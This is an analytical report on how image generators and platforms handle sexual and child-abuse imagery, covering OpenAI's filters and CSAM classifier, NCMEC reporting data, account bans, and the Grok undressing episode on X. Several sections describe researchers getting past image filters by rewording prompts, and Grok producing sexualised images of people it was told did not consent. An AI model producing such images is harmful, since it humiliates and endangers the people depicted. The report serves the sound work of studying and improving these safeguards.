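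The newer models weren't clearly better than the old one. In the same test, 1.09% of prompts led to a visible forbidden image with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare, the other Images 2.5 model, and 1.64% with Images 2.0, but none of the differences was statistically significant, in any category or overall. The rate for Images 2.0 was also about twice the 0.87% and 0.84% in its own card, so comparing leak rates across cards is a poor way to measure progress. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for Images 2.6, which launched in November 2026, so Images 2.5 is no longer the current system.

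### Detecting child abuse images

Hash matching can't detect a newly generated abuse image because nobody has catalogued it yet. OpenAI runs uploads through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to find new material.

Until recently, outsiders had almost no information on how well such classifiers work. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its new CSAM classifier. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the classifier alongside other measures, including some that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. NCMEC gave the company controlled access to material from past cases so that it could train and test the classifier without generating such material.

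*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble those the classifier processes in use, it will be least likely to detect the abuse of Black children.

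These figures cover only the classifier, not ChatGPT's other filters, and its recall on newly generated images may differ. A company using the classifier could miss fewer images by acting on lower scores, but it would also flag more innocent pictures, such as a family's beach photos, which a human reviewer would have to sort out.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that other makers of CSAM classifiers publish no such cards. Platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of these tools to detect material that isn't yet on any list, and the others may have the same gap or a worse one. OpenAI therefore deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing number, since an overall recall figure would have hidden the problem.

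### What outside testers got past the filters

OpenAI's tests use a fixed set of prompts, but someone who wants a forbidden image can keep changing the request until a version works. Outside researchers have done this several times in 2026.

Researchers at Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexualised images, including nudity. The BBC reported their findings in June. The people in the images were AI-generated adults. But according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, Mindgard had earlier found a way to make nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, and the researchers then showed the BBC a new image they had made another way.

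The researchers had reported the June problem to OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. They think OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they got around the block easily. After the BBC contacted it, the company took further action, and has been steering the model itself away from producing images in response to the prompt. That makes sense if the filters can't reliably recognise the request. The case also shows how much fixing a filter can depend on someone outside the company noticing the fault.

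In July, Mindgard found a similar weakness in Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that it produced images of nude women and bloody body parts. In October, the Swiss news report *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026) described researchers who had got past the nudity filters of OpenAI and Google. The researchers thought newer models might be even more vulnerable.

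OpenAI's own tests and the outside tests measure different things, so their results can differ without conflicting. OpenAI's fixed prompts show how often the filters fail on attacks that the company has already thought of. The leak rate on sexual prompts fell from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 0.52% for Sunburst, a difference of perhaps three prompts. The outside tests show that other attacks exist, and one that works reliably may be enough for anyone who learns of it. But they don't show how often an attack works, because a reporter who sees a few forbidden images can't tell whether the method works every time or once in fifty attempts.

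Other harmful edits may get through because the filter's policy doesn't cover them. In October the Guardian asked several chatbots to remove the hijab from a picture of a woman, after a far-right member of the French parliament posted a photo of a real Muslim woman altered to remove her hijab. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) summarises the results. ChatGPT and Grok made the edit. Google's Gemini first declined, on the grounds that it couldn't change a real person's appearance without their consent, but made the edit when the Guardian reworded the request.

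The woman in the test picture was AI-generated, so the edit had no victim, and the tools might have treated a photo of a real person differently. But a nudity filter would not flag the result, which shows a clothed woman with her hair visible. If a provider banned such edits, its filter would have to distinguish a stranger's photo from that of a woman who wants to see how a haircut would look on her, which may not be possible from the picture alone.

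### Permitted requests that filters block

OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 and 2.5 include no figures for how many permitted requests the filters blocked. Without them, it is hard to judge the recall of 96.1% or compare the two modes of Images 2.0. For example, if instant mode's filters block many more harmless requests, users might reasonably prefer thinking mode even though it lets through just as much prohibited content.

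The most recent official figures are from March 2025, when GPT-4o's filters alone wrongly blocked 0.4% of permitted requests modelled on real use. At that rate, the filters would wrongly block 16 million of 4 billion weekly requests. OpenAI has since rebuilt its filters, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

Users' complaints suggest that whether a request is blocked can also depend on how they reach the model. The developer mentioned in the previous section found that the API blocked requests that ChatGPT fulfilled. A user in *June 2026 (Theme: Through Time)*, a thread about image prompts on OpenAI's forum, described a prompt containing the word "woman" that worked in ChatGPT but not through the API. The user thought "model" might be a safer word in the API. These are only two people's experiences, and the results of the 2025 benchmark by Cheng and colleagues suggest the opposite.

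Such differences could come from different settings, refusals by the chat model, or rewording. ChatGPT's chat model may rephrase a request before passing it on, so the filters don't necessarily check the same text in both services. A developer can also add a filter, such as OpenAI's free classifier, on top of OpenAI's own. If customers of an online clothes shop then can't get a picture of a woman in a swimsuit, the shop may have trouble finding out which filter blocked it.

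## Do account bans and reports to the authorities stop misuse?

After a filter blocks a request, the user can write another one. Account enforcement limits how long this can go on, and in the worst cases it involves the police. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. The company clearly detects a great deal of abuse, but it is much harder to find out whether the people behind it stopped, opened new accounts or were ever contacted by the police.

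### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law that makes online services publish data on their moderation, describes how the company handles repeated violations. An automated system records each account's violations and warns the user that more could get the account closed. If the user continues, OpenAI may cut off one service or close the account. Human reviewers typically confirm the violations that can lead to closure, and a person reviews any appeal.

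OpenAI acts faster on suspected CSAM. If the Thorn classifier flags an uploaded file, OpenAI withdraws it until a moderator has reviewed it. If the moderator judges the file illegal, OpenAI removes it permanently, reports it to NCMEC and bans the account. It also bans the accounts of users who only ask for such material.

In November 2026, OpenAI added milder steps for people who use ChatGPT to look for abusive material, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI deletes the conversation, pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, and shows a warning that explains the consequences and points to specialist help. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, then account closure or a report to the authorities. A pause does less damage than a ban if the flag was a mistake, and it may be enough to deter someone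 at an early stage, but it gives a determined user more chances to try again.

What happens to the pupil with the classmate's photo depends largely on whether the provider realises that the classmate is fifteen. If it does, OpenAI's stated rule is to ban the pupil and file a report. If it thinks she is an adult, the pupil has still broken the rules but may receive only a warning. If the pupil uses another company's app that calls OpenAI's model, OpenAI notifies the developer, who can then ban the pupil. OpenAI bans developers who let such problems persist.

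Federal law requires US companies to report CSAM once they know of it. What happens next depends on what the company includes in the report. In NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, a "referral" is a report that gives the police enough to act on, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. An "informational" report lacks these or concerns an image that many people have already reported. In 2025, 77% of all reports involved users outside the US, so NCMEC usually has to pass the case to a foreign police force.

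### Five attempts or fifty

Sunburst's measured leak rate on hostile prompts was 1.09%, compared with the invented 2% used in the first section's calculation of repeated attempts. At the measured rate, the chance of getting at least one forbidden image is about 42% after fifty independent attempts and 5% after five. To reduce the chance over fifty attempts from 42% to 5% through its filters alone, OpenAI would have to cut the leak rate to about a tenth of the measured rate.

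Real attempts aren't independent, however. Someone who sends the same prompt fifty times will often get the same answer fifty times. Suppose one prompt in 92 always works and the other 91 never do, which also gives an average success rate of 1.09%. A user who picks one prompt at random and keeps repeating it has a 1.09% chance of success however often they try. A user who rewords the request after each block may improve with practice. Someone who copies a working prompt from a forum may need only one attempt, so a limit of five would not stop them.

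A provider can also count only the attempts that it notices. A successful attempt has got past the filters, so it may leave no flag on the account. The same may be true of a safe completion. This could make a large difference between types of misuse, as Sunburst's results suggest. Suppose that only blocked requests count as flags, and that the provider closes the account at the fifth flag:

- The safeguards blocked 89% of sexual prompts. A user would reach the limit after five or six attempts on average, with about a 3% chance of getting a forbidden image first.
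- They blocked only 10% of prompts about wrongdoing, because most of these ended in a safe image. A user would get about fifty attempts, with a 71% chance of a forbidden image before the ban.

The limit of five is invented, attempts are again treated as independent, and the wrongdoing figure may rest on seven leaked images. Still, safe completions can weaken account enforcement if nobody records them. A provider could avoid this by flagging each request that the model recognises as harmful and softens.

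### What OpenAI's reports count

The first row of this table comes from WIRED reporting quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. The other rows come from OpenAI and the current figures in its *Trust & transparency*.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Content per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
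| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Between the first two periods, reports rose 79-fold but pieces of content rose only 23-fold. The average report went from more than three items to one, so part of the increase in reports probably reflects a change in how OpenAI bundles them. The 23-fold rise in content over one year is still very large, though the totals don't show how much of it was growth in misuse. Growth then slowed to 69% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

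The number of reports can exceed the number of offenders, because OpenAI may report the same user or the same file several times. It also sends supplementary reports when it learns more about a serious case, such as ongoing abuse of a child.

The reports also don't all concern image generation, because they cover uploads and requests across OpenAI's products. The company has described users who upload abuse images and ask ChatGPT for a detailed description, and others who use such images in sexual role-play. A ban may well be the right response, but these users haven't asked for a new picture. The figure of 126,597 therefore doesn't show how many times people tried to make CSAM with ChatGPT's image generator, let alone how many times they succeeded.

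### NCMEC's 1.5 million AI-related reports

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the AI-related reports of 2025 as follows.

| What the reports concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
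| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no text prompt | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000+ |

Amazon has since had people review all 1,098,047 of these matches it reported from its training data. They confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. Nearly three quarters of the year's AI-related reports therefore concerned files that were not CSAM and that no user had done anything with on an Amazon service.

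The remaining rows don't give a reliable success rate, although 7,000 reports of generating or possessing CSAM and 30,000 of attempts might seem to imply that about one attempt in five succeeds. The first group includes people who only possessed AI-made images, which they could have made with a downloaded model or received from someone else. Attempts that no filter noticed, which are the most likely to have succeeded, appear in neither group. One person can also account for many reports. And if even a small part of the 133,000 unclear reports belonged in either row, the ratio would change greatly.

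NCMEC's larger total of 182,000 reports of "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material has a similar problem. It appears to be the sum of three rows, and four fifths of it comes from the row without text prompts. NCMEC's web page on generative AI describes the users in that row as using AI to "engage or alter" an abuse file, while NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) describes them as altering or manipulating files. If "engage" includes uploading a file to a chatbot, many of them may not have been trying to make an image.

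### How the total became a count of AI-made images

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. The headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet". Most reports came from Amazon, and only the company and perhaps NCMEC knew what they contained. A press release for a US Senate bill repeated the claim of a surge in AI-made material. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* also reported a surge in "AI-generated exploitation".

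In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blames much of the confusion on the "Generative AI" box on the CyberTipline form. A company might tick it because a user made an abuse image, typed a request for one or uploaded an old photograph with a prompt, or because the company found abuse images in its training data. NCMEC replied that it was rebuilding its reporting system over several years to allow more detail, but that companies would still decide what to tell it. Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its fingerprint.

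Pfefferkorn criticises both organisations, which seems fair. NCMEC designed an ambiguous form and let the misunderstanding continue for months, and Amazon could have cleared it up in a few sentences. Her most encouraging conclusion is that reports of AI-made CSAM are "very low-volume", but companies may report little of the material either because little exists or because they often don't recognise it.

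NCMEC's data on individual files point to the second explanation. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff classed more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated. The companies that reported files had labelled only about 11,000 that way, 7% as many, although the reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023. One likely reason is that the social network that finds an image often can't tell how someone made it. The company whose model produced the image would know, but may never see it posted.

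The number of reports is far higher than the number of AI-made images companies have found, and companies label only some of those images as AI-made. When a label is missing, NCMEC's staff have to work out whether the image is AI-made, because police need to know whether it shows a real child who may still be in danger.

### Comparing providers

Of the 485,000 reports in early 2025, OpenAI's 75,000 made up most of those that didn't come from Amazon. OpenAI has an enormous number of users and scans what they upload, while a provider that didn't check for abuse would have none to report. OpenAI's high count therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT is the tool most open to abuse.

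Whether police can use the reports is a better basis for comparison. NCMEC named twelve companies that each sent at least 100 reports in 2025, with more than half of each company's reports lacking the information needed to work out where the offence took place. They included xAI, Amazon AI Services and Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software. Without a location, NCMEC can't refer a case to a local police force, so the offender may only lose an account. X threatened in January 2026 to suspend people who used Grok to make illegal images, but if xAI's reports had not improved, police would have been unlikely to pursue most of those people. NCMEC says xAI's and Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

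Some smaller companies have published results from their trials of OpenAI's new CSAM classifier. At invideo AI, which makes video tools, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. At fal, which runs image and video models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as CSAM that was not already on any list. These numbers can't be compared directly, because one counts bans and the other confirmed images, and invideo's may include lower-confidence flags. But both companies would have made many mistakes by automatically banning every flagged user.

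The Digital Services Act requires services to count their moderation actions by type, which should also make it possible to compare bans. However, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company counts warnings as suspensions of the service, so the suspension figures overstate how many people lost access. If OpenAI restricts a picture and also closes the account, it counts two actions for one piece of content. The data also don't separate image generation from other uses of ChatGPT.

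According to No AI Lockout, a website that tracks account restrictions at AI companies, OpenAI has no single public table of lockouts and appeals comparable to Anthropic's. A table showing how many accounts OpenAI closed over images, how many users appealed and how many won would reveal more about this layer than the CyberTipline totals do.

### Banned users who return

OpenAI has investigators who look for banned users returning under new accounts, but it hasn't said how many come back or how many it catches. A ban limits a user's attempts only if new accounts are hard to get. At Sunburst's leak rate, a user who makes five attempts on each of ten accounts is back to a 42% chance of success.

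Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. After Microsoft went to court and seized the group's infrastructure in 2023, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. The buyers mostly wanted the accounts for spam, extortion and similar crimes, so the case isn't evidence about image generators. It does suggest that a provider can make new accounts scarcer, though not scarce enough to keep out someone willing to pay. A pupil may give up after one ban, or may sign up again with a second email address.

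A banned user can also go to a competitor. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme in which technology companies share warning signs of child sexual exploitation. If OpenAI shares warning signs about a banned user, another member may be able to recognise the same person. Lantern covers only child exploitation, so it would not help a woman whose colleague makes sexual images of her with one service after another.

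### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Banning accounts does little to stop offenders who use someone else's account. Members of a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and sold access to other people, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities. Banning those accounts would have punished the customers whose credentials the group had stolen.

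In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, which allowed it to seize a website that the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members of the group then began to blame one another, and that some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the US but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and it was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors.

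In a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, Microsoft credits the seizure with cutting off the group's income. The list mentions no arrests in this case, although it records arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two others. Criminal investigations can take years and may be secret, so there could still be charges. Microsoft also gives no figures for how many images the group's customers made before and after the seizure. The sender of one message to its lawyers claimed that a single reselling service had over 3,500 users, but Microsoft suspected that some of the messages the lawyers received came from group members trying to shift the blame. The suit evidently disrupted one business, but how much abuse it prevented is unknown. Few providers have the money or investigators to bring a similar case.

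### Do the reports lead to arrests?

NCMEC's annual report counts referrals to the police, but not arrests or convictions. NCMEC knows of more than 275 victims of AI-made abuse images whom investigators have identified, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. The annual report doesn't show how many of these investigations began with a report from the company whose model made the images.

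Some cases begin with a report from the platform where the material was uploaded, after the images already exist. In October 2026, sheriff's deputies in Texas accused a teenager of possessing AI-generated CSAM and uploading it to TikTok. TikTok had shared information about the material with NCMEC, according to CBS News' *North Texas teen accused of possessing, uploading AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026). A report from the generator's provider could in principle come sooner, perhaps before the user had obtained any image.

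OpenAI's figures on government requests give a rough idea of how often the police follow up on reports. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI sent NCMEC 107,817 reports, according to No AI Lockout. In the same period, it received 75 requests for the content of accounts, for example through search warrants, and disclosed content from 84 accounts. It also disclosed names, payment details or similar data from 307 accounts, and data from one more in an emergency. Even if every request had concerned child abuse, that would be at most 392 accounts. Requests rose markedly in the first half of 2026, to 146 for content, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies, but were still very few compared with the 126,597 reports.

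The police may still have acted on the rest. A CyberTipline report may already contain the image and the user's details, and an officer can ask the user's network provider to identify an internet address without contacting OpenAI. Many reports are duplicates, and investigations can start long after a report arrives. Still, an officer who wanted the suspect's other conversations would normally have to ask OpenAI for them, which evidently happens in only a small fraction of cases. For most people OpenAI reports, the ban may be the only consequence they notice.

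### Wrongful bans and appeals

A user banned by mistake can lose an account with years of work in it, whereas a mistaken filter block only stops one picture. If the accusation behind the ban concerns children, the police may also receive the user's name. Amazon's false positives show how badly automated scanning can go wrong when a company sets a low threshold and reports the results without human review. Amazon does have people verify the matches in Amazon Photos, its picture storage service, where it reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025.

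Better classifiers reduce the problem. OpenAI estimates that its new one would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. If so, nearly all the flags that disappear would have been false alarms. Human review should catch many of the remaining false alarms if reviewers have time to look at the context.

Public complaints about OpenAI's bans are impossible to verify, and people who did break the rules have every reason to make them too. The complaints still suggest how errors might arise. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user suspects that a moderation bot they had built caused the ban. The bot was instructed to delete sexual content involving children, so its instructions contained words that a classifier might look for. The suspension email mentioned an earlier warning that the user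 says never came. In *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, a user says they were co-writing erotic fiction whose characters were all at least 22, and that their appeal was rejected at once.

According to OpenAI's current help page, users can appeal warnings, temporary suspensions and account closures. The company said in its 2024 report that a human agent reviewed appeals against closures. An instant rejection would be hard to reconcile with human review, if the user's description is accurate and the practice hasn't changed.

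Without figures for image generators, the closest evidence comes from social networks. Tumblr users in the EU won 42% of their appeals in late 2025, or 47% excluding duplicates, according to *Appeals by Reporters* from Tumblr's owner, Automattic. Those appeals concerned both posts and accounts. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes between social networks and their EU users, overturned the platform's decision in more than three quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025).

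Neither figure measures the share of bans that are wrong. People who believe they are innocent are more likely to appeal, and users won some of the Appeals Centre's cases by default because the platform had sent nothing for it to review. Appeals Centre Europe complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of disputes over account suspensions, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content. This may be unavoidable with suspected CSAM, since a company can hardly send such images to an outside arbitrator. The user may also struggle to prove the company wrong, because someone locked out of an account can't check what they wrote.

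## What reduced the mass undressing of people by Grok on X?

At the end of December 2025, X users began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and by 8 January it had posted an estimated three million sexualised images. X first threatened to suspend the users responsible, which had no visible effect. It then limited image generation to paying customers, and finally stopped Grok's X account from putting real people in revealing clothes. These two restrictions sharply reduced the abuse on X, but Grok's own app and website continued to produce the same kinds of images, as well as far more explicit ones.

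Because the measures came days apart, the counts before and after each one give some idea of its effect. But public anger, official pressure and users' behaviour also changed during those two weeks, and may have affected the counts too.

### A generator that published its own pictures

xAI owned X, so one company ran both the generator and the social network. (The AI company now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.) Grok has a public account on X, and anyone could reply to a stranger's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the altered picture in the same thread, where the woman and her followers could see it. A ChatGPT user, by contrast, has to save an image and post it somewhere before it can humiliate anyone in public.

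For *Grok Unleashed*, a report by the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replied to somebody else. Some posts only asked Grok a question, but at least a quarter asked for an image. In one thread, a teenager made a harmless request for a picture of herself, and other users then told Grok to put her in a bikini and pose her sexually. Grok complied each time. Only 6% of the images collected showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

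Because X and Grok had the same owner, the company could see the prompt, the finished picture, the user's account and any complaints about the post. Most providers and platforms see only part of this. X could therefore have acted at any layer, from refusing the prompt to removing the post, without another company's help.

### Counting the images

Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, based these totals on data from an analytics company. Requests had been growing all month and surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

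The totals include harmless pictures. To find out how many were sexualised, the newspaper ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) classified a random sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI. It counted 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

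| Who counted | Dates of the images | What they counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% | None |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women, men and children | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

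The two larger estimates differ partly because the newspaper counted only women and chose a cautious figure. CCDH's definition was also broad enough that an ordinary beach photo could qualify. It covered realistic pictures of anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

None of these studies measured consent, so nobody knows how many of CCDH's three million images showed a real person who hadn't agreed. Because CCDH didn't look at the prompts, its total includes images of people who don't exist and of any users who asked for a bikini picture of themselves. Bouchaud's data on replies suggest that such users were a minority.

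CCDH found 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few images, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen that range. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as CSAM. Some may be, but CCDH's definition includes swimwear, and a picture of a child in a swimsuit doesn't automatically meet the legal test.

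Even the lowest of these estimates far exceeds what earlier sites held. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, had 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

### The threat of suspensions

On 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety team gave a similar warning that mentioned permanent suspensions and the police. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that the company announced no changes to Grok.

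On 5 and 6 January, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok's account for 24 hours. She counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, compared with an average of 79 on the other five leading sites for such material, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, while the New York Times estimate averages 200,000 a day over the whole nine days. The two counts used different methods, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the threat worked. The threat may have deterred some people, but clearly not enough of them.

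The threat applied only to illegal content, and many of the pictures showed adults in bikinis, which laws such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act may not cover. X also seems to have enforced its rules poorly. Maddie, a 23-year-old student, found on New Year's Day that two strangers had used Grok to alter a photo of her and her boyfriend in a bar. The first had removed the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the second had replaced the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the pictures and heard nothing. When she reported another post by one of the same users, X replied that it broke no rules.

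Bans might have worked if X had carried them out. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British research group, collected 1,625 abusive requests to Grok from a single hour on 7 January. CIR's *Grok'd* attributes a substantial share of the abuse to prolific users, without giving a percentage. Of the 20 most prolific accounts, six were created in 2025 and the rest were older, so most of these users risked losing accounts they had held for at least a year. That should make the threat of a ban more effective, if they believed it.

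But the 20,000 images that Bouchaud collected came from 8,500 people, an average of just over two each. His collection was incomplete, so the true average must be higher, but most of the abuse would probably have continued even if X had closed a few hundred accounts.

Prosecution would have been slower still. CIR suggests that authorities could pursue offenders in places with suitable laws, such as the UK and the EU. It found at least a rough location for 16 of the top 20 accounts, but only two of those were in the UK or the EU. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that xAI sued one Grok user in July 2026 over alleged CSAM, apparently the first such case. She also cites NCMEC's finding that more than 90% of xAI's reports lacked key information.

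### Limiting the generator to paying users

On 8 and 9 January, users on X began receiving messages from Grok that they needed a subscription to generate or edit images. Until then, X had offered both free, with a daily limit. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) adds that the separate Grok app stayed free.

Conger and colleagues say that this significantly reduced the number of images, but they don't say by how much. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives some indication. Verified users, most of whom pay for a subscription, accounted for 22% of the images that Grok's account generated before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

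If the verified users had kept generating images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by 78%, from an average of about 490,000 a day during the surge to roughly 108,000. That would still be three times the daily number before Musk's bikini picture. The real fall could have been smaller, because some free users may have subscribed, or larger, because paying users may have lost interest.

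A paywall blocks free users' harmless requests, such as a picture of a birthday cake, but still lets subscribers generate undressed images of a colleague. Virginia's attorney general, who sued Musk's companies in November 2026, argues that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*).

CIR argues more favourably that because subscribers usually have to give billing details, the company can identify offenders more easily and make it harder for them to return under a new account. X accepts some payments in cryptocurrency, which weakens this argument, but a casual user is unlikely to go to that trouble. A paywall could therefore make bans more effective by reducing the number of returning users, a problem that limits account enforcement elsewhere. This would depend on X actually banning subscribers,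 and X has published no figures on how many it banned.

The paywall also didn't cover every way of editing pictures on X. X had apparently closed the route through public replies to Grok, but Matthews (2026) found in a test for the Washington Times that on 15 January free users could still alter a picture by clicking on it and choosing the edit button.

### The block on revealing edits

On 14 January, X announced "technological measures" to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to paying users too. X also said it would block such images in places where they are illegal, according to the German broadcaster DW. X didn't explain whether it had retrained the model, changed its instructions or added a filter.

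AI Forensics found that around half of the images in its sample from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% did.

Most of this fall must have come before X announced its changes to what Grok would produce. Those changes are the obvious explanation, but they can account for the fall only if X had already introduced them, or an earlier version, without saying so. Several other explanations are possible.

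The paywall could have changed the mix of users, if subscribers had always asked for fewer such pictures. For this to explain the whole fall, fewer than 10% of subscribers' images before the paywall would have had to show minimal attire, compared with about 65% of free users' images. That's arithmetically possible, but it's hard to see why the two groups would have differed so much. AI Forensics could test this by splitting its earlier sample into verified and unverified users.

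People may also have stopped making these requests on X because they had tired of the joke, been frightened by the publicity or moved to Grok's website. Fewer requests would lower the share even if Grok had not changed. And if X had started deleting the worst pictures quickly, some would have disappeared before AI Forensics could collect them.

Conger and colleagues found that, after the announcement, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, although it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. This is the best evidence that Grok itself changed, because a loss of interest among users can't explain why it ignored requests they were still making. But the leotards suggest that part of the improvement was a matter of definition, since a picture may no longer count as minimal attire and still be just as unwelcome to the woman in it.

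The two restrictions probably worked together, with the paywall mainly reducing the number of images and the change to Grok mainly altering their content. If the paywall left 22 of every 100 images, and the share in minimal attire then fell from 53% to 10%, only about four of every 100 images of people in minimal attire would remain. This rough calculation relies on the guess about subscribers, but it fits what reporters saw. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* confirms that by early February, Grok's public account was no longer producing such images on the same scale.

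X could probably have done much of this earlier. CIR found that more than half the requests in its sample used the same or similar phrases, whose only purpose was to strip or degrade someone. It concludes that even simply blocking key phrases would have stemmed the abuse. Requests were somewhat less repetitive than the sample suggests, because CIR found them by searching for keywords. Users would also have tried other wordings once the first ones failed. But with so many copied prompts, even an imperfect filter could have made a large difference.

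### What Grok's app and website still produced

The January restrictions on X left Grok's separate app and website largely unchanged. Users could make images there with full nudity and sexual acts, much more explicit than the pictures on X. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Some showed political figures or people who may have been minors. On 20 January, users could still make sexualised images of individuals.

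The website required less of its users than X did. CIR's researchers needed no login, bank card or identity check, and where the site asked about age, they only had to tick a box. One researcher uploaded a childhood photo of themselves and got back a picture of the child in a bikini. The pupil in the earlier example would have had little trouble using the site. According to Harrison Dupré, a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee similarly alleges that abusers turned one girl's yearbook and homecoming photos into sexual images and spread them online.

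Reuters ran the most systematic test of what Grok would still generate. Nine reporters submitted fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions.

| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

The success rate fell between the two rounds, but a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, and Reuters couldn't say whether Grok had changed. The prompts were also chosen to be provocative, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users succeeded.

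In 31 of the 45 first-round cases where Grok complied, the reporters had warned it that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. One reporter explained that a shy colleague had been abused as a child and definitely didn't consent. A photo can't show a lack of consent, but this prompt stated it, and Grok still produced the picture. It produced more after the reporter wrote that the man was crying.

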